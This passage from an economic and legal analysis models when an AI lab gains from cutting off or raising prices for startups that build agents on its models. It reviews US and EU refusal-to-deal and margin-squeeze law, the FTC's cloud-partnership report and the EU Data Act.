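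Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, discusses two competition concerns about makers of large models. One is that the market could tip towards a single dominant company. The other is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several levels of the industry.

### When cutting off a startup pays

Now suppose rival labs keep the price of tokens down to $12 a month per user, while agents sell for $24 because they are less alike than models. The lab earns $8 from each of the startup's users, after spending $4 to run the model. It earns $14 from each user of its own agent, after spending $4 on the model and $6 on the harness and support. The startup earns the $6 difference, which the lab can get only if the user chooses the lab's agent instead.

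Let w be what the lab earns per user through the startup, r what it earns per user of its own agent, and d the share of the startup's users who move to the lab's agent after a cutoff. If the startup has N users, the lab earns N × w before the cutoff and N × d × r afterwards. The cutoff pays if:

N × d × r > N × w, which means d > w / r

With w = $8 and r = $14, d must exceed 57 percent. If the startup has 100,000 users, the lab gives up $800,000 a month. It makes $980,000 if 70 percent of them move to its agent, but only $280,000 if 20 percent do.

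Rivals lower d in two ways. Another lab can supply the startup with a model good enough to keep its users, and other agents can attract those who leave. If the startup keeps a share k of its users, and a share m of the leavers choose the lab's own agent, then:

d = (1 − k) × m

| After the cutoff, with 100,000 users | k | m | d | Lab's monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute model and no other agent | 0% | 100% | 100% | +$600,000 |
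| No substitute model, but other agents | 0% | 60% | 60% | +$40,000 |
| A substitute that keeps half the users | 50% | 60% | 30% | −$380,000 |
| A substitute that keeps nine in ten | 90% | 60% | 6% | −$716,000 |

If the startup can keep at least 43 percent of its users, cutting it off can't be profitable for the lab, even if everyone who leaves switches to the lab's agent. Cursor would probably have kept far more than that without OpenAI's models, which served about 5 percent of its traffic. OpenAI therefore had little to gain in the short run from trying to win Cursor's users for Codex, which makes its stated worry about how SpaceX would use the models more believable.

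But the simple condition often overstates the cost of a cutoff, because the lab may recover some of the lost income elsewhere. Ronald Mannak, the one customer known to have left Windsurf over Claude, moved to Cursor, where Anthropic could still earn money from his use of Claude. If half of a startup's users move to other startups that run on the same lab's model, the lab loses only half of w. In the example, the share of users who must choose the lab's own agent then falls from 57 to 29 percent. A lab can therefore refuse one startup fairly cheaply while it supplies all the others, but refusing every startup at once would cost much more, unless users had no other lab's agent to go to.

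Scarce capacity has a similar effect. Let v be what the lab could earn by selling the capacity used by one of the startup's users to somebody else. If an agent user needs the same capacity in either product, a cutoff frees enough to serve the d who move to the lab's agent and to sell the rest. The condition becomes:

d × r + (1 − d) × v > w, which means d > (w − v) / (r − v)

If v is $6, d only has to exceed 25 percent. If other buyers would pay as much as the startup does, v is $8 and any gain in users makes the cutoff profitable. Anthropic was probably close to that position when it refused Windsurf, since it said it was short of capacity. If demand fell below the computing power that Anthropic has promised to buy, v would be close to zero, because Anthropic would have to pay for the idle machines anyway. Each dollar from a startup would then be almost all gain.

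Whether cutting off a startup is profitable also depends on how the lab prices its own agent. In the earlier example of a developer whose agent used $78 worth of tokens in a month with caching, Anthropic would keep about $66 after serving costs if a startup paid the list price. If the same developer subscribed directly, Anthropic would keep $8 on a $20 plan, $88 on a $100 plan and $188 on a $200 plan. Cutting off the startup would lose money even if every user moved to the $20 plan, since w would be larger than r. It would be profitable if more than 75 percent moved to the $100 plan, or if more than 35 percent moved to the $200 plan. A low flat price wins users from a startup, but the lab then earns less from them than it did when they were the startup's customers.

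### Raising the price instead

A lab can harm a startup by raising its costs without cutting it off. Steven Salop and David Scheffman made this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), in reply to the view that excluding rivals is rarely profitable. A company can profit without driving its rival out of business, because a rival with higher costs has to charge more or offer less, and some of its customers leave.

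Suppose the lab raises the price of tokens by $2 a month per user and loses 25 of every 100 users it serves through the startup. The 75 who remain bring in an extra $150 a month, but the lab loses the $200 a month it earned from the other 25. A lab without its own agent would therefore leave the price alone. If the lab has an agent and four of the 25 subscribe to it, they bring in $56, and the lab comes out $6 ahead. The price rise is profitable if more than about 14 percent of the lost users choose the lab's agent, compared with 57 percent for a complete cutoff.

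A lab that wants to profit from its position would therefore usually start with a squeeze. Rival labs also limit how far it can squeeze a startup. If the $2 increase led the startup to move half its users to another lab's model, the lab would gain $100 from the users who stayed and lose $400 from those who moved. To make up the difference, it would need 22 of the 50 users who moved to choose its own agent, which is unlikely if most of them are still happy with the startup's.

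List prices have recently fallen. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Moonshot sells its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, Sacra reports, which suggests that it can't squeeze its customers freely.

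Yeni Şafak reports that in August open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers probably moved a lot of easy work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude on harder tasks. If so, a startup that sells an agent for difficult programming would have fewer ways to avoid a lab's price rise than one whose agent sorts emails.

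A lab can also squeeze a startup without changing its list price, for example by lowering the startup's rate limits. Other customers may not notice, so this puts the lab's reputation at less risk than an announced cutoff would.

### What other customers learn

Cutting off a startup can reduce a lab's sales to its other customers, who may fear that they will be next. Suppose the cutoff of a startup with 100,000 users earns the lab an extra $180,000 a month, as it does when 70 percent of those users switch. If the lab earns $100 million a month from its other API customers, it loses that gain when those customers move 0.18 percent of their business elsewhere.

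A startup may move its business to another lab even when its supplier hasn't cut it off. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report relayed by Sacra. OpenAI also sells its own agents, and no frontier lab promises to stay out of applications. This suggests that Spellbook wanted a supplier that wasn't competing with it yet, or simply a second one.

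Damage to Anthropic's reputation is harder to find in its results. Anthropic refused to supply Windsurf in mid-2025, and its revenue still rose twelvefold that year. Some startups may have bought less than they would have otherwise, but growth on that scale would hide the loss. By September 2026, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, according to Sacra, meaning customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

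That figure also shows how much future income a lab might lose by dropping a growing startup. A customer that pays $10 million this year could pay $90 million next year if it grew as fast as the group as a whole. But the lab's own agent may grow just as fast, in which case the condition d > w / r stays the same. Future sales give the lab more reason for caution only if it expects the startup to attract users that its own agent wouldn't. If the lab expects the startup to replace the lab's models with in-house ones, it has less reason to be cautious, because it would lose those sales anyway.

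The reason a lab gives also affects whether its other customers look for another supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI both justified their decisions by saying that a rival lab owned the startup or was expected to, so a startup with no plans to sell could conclude that it was safe. If a lab had instead refused a startup for being too successful, every successful customer would have had reason to look elsewhere.

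### American law

American companies may generally choose whom they do business with. The Sherman Act limits that freedom when a company refuses business in order to gain or keep a monopoly. A startup suing a lab under the act would first have to define a market and show that the lab has monopoly power in it, or is dangerously close to having it. Courts rarely find such power when a company's share is below half. One unsourced estimate puts Anthropic's share of the coding-agent market at about half, but startups buy models, which several labs sell. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long.

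The most useful precedent for a startup is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the joint ticket and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. By turning down profitable sales, it had shown that it was willing to lose income and annoy skiers to weaken a rival.

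Windsurf's experience resembles this in some ways. Anthropic had sold it Claude, presumably at a profit, and then cut off most of the supply, although Windsurf offered to pay for all of it. But Anthropic faced competition from other model suppliers, was short of capacity, and expected a rival to buy Windsurf, and each of those facts would help its defence.

Later cases have weakened a startup's position. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company sued Verizon for giving competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building valuable things and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. A lab that spends billions of dollars on training would make the same argument.

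A federal appeals court decided a closer case in 2013. Microsoft had given Novell, whose word processor WordPerfect competed with Microsoft's Office programs, early access to certain features of Windows 95, then withdrew it. The court ruled for Microsoft because Novell hadn't shown that withdrawing access reduced Microsoft's overall profit in the short term. By this reasoning, the lab in the example above has a better defence if more than 57 percent of the startup's users switch, because the cutoff then makes money immediately. The startup's case looks stronger if the cutoff loses money at first, but the lab then has less reason to attempt it.

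American law gives startups even less protection against a squeeze. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers that rented lines from AT&T complained that it charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little for internet service, that they couldn't compete. The Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals has no duty to leave them a profit margin. The providers could still have won by showing that AT&T's retail price was predatory. That would have required proof that the price was below AT&T's own costs and that AT&T had a good prospect of recovering the loss later. A startup that complained about a lab's cheap subscriptions would have to prove the same two things about the lab.

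### European law

European law is stricter once a company is dominant, and courts generally presume dominance at a lasting market share of 50 percent. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a company supplied a raw material to Zoja, an Italian maker of a tuberculosis drug. It then decided to make the drug itself and refused Zoja further supplies. The European Court of Justice found this abusive, since a dominant supplier may not eliminate an existing customer just because it has started competing with that customer. A lab that launched an agent and cut off the startups buying its model would be doing much the same, but it would break the rule only if it were dominant.

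The court made new claims hard to win in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court held that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner had substitutes, since he could use the post or sell through shops. Showing that his newspaper was too small to pay for its own network wasn't enough either, because he had to show that even a publisher as large as his rival couldn't pay for one. A startup would almost certainly fail that test as long as it could rent a comparable model from another lab.

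A 2025 ruling on Android Auto removed the hardest part of the test for platforms that a company builds for outside developers. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking charging stations, and Google refused to make it work on Android Auto, its system for car screens. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court of Justice ruled that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app can survive without the platform, as long as the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers. A company can still charge a fair price for access, and it can refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or integrity or is technically impossible.

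A model API looks more like Android Auto than a newspaper's delivery vans, because labs build it for outsiders to make products with. If a European court agreed, a dominant lab would need a good reason to refuse one startup what it sells to the startup's competitors. Fear of distillation might qualify as a security reason. The ruling would fit less well for a model that a lab hasn't yet opened to other companies, such as OpenAI's deep research model during its first 144 days.

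European law also treats a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right. Authorities test whether the dominant company's retail business could make a profit if it paid the same wholesale price as its rivals. A lab that sells a $20 subscription to someone who uses $78 worth of tokens would fail the test for that subscriber. It might pass for its subscribers as a group, because many use far less, so the outcome would depend on usage data that only the lab has.

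Even a startup with a good case could run out of money or users before it won. Enel asked Google for access in 2018, and the Court of Justice did not rule until 2025. Authorities can move faster in urgent cases. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp while it investigated whether the terms were illegal. That dispute concerned access to users through a messaging service, and Meta's position in messaging is much stronger than any lab's in models.

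### Partnerships and switching rules

American regulators have looked more closely at the cloud companies that supply the labs. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a lab to change cloud companies, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

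The report's concerns apply to a lab's dependence on a cloud company that makes competing models, which resembles a startup's dependence on a lab that makes competing agents. The report would help a startup mainly if regulators stopped cloud companies from favouring their partners, because the startup could then rent computing power or a rival's model on better terms. According to Alba and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

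The European Union's Data Act regulates how cloud customers switch suppliers. Since September 2025 a customer has been able to leave on two months' notice and move its data and other digital assets within 30 days, and from January 2027 the provider may not charge for the move. These rules don't help a customer whose supplier ends the contract, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out when OpenAI gave Cursor notice. Cursor's European users were protected only by the notice period in a contract between two American companies.

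As of late August 2026, nobody had ruled on whether the Data Act covers model APIs, according to The Next Web, though the act's definition of a cloud service is broad. If the act does apply, it could modestly help a startup leaving a lab because of a price rise. The startup already holds its own prompts, tools and test results. Its main difficulties are adapting them to another model and finding enough capacity, and a right to export data wouldn't help with either.

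The disputes over Windsurf and Cursor didn't test any of these laws, because neither led to a court decision on whether a lab has to keep supplying a startup it competes with.
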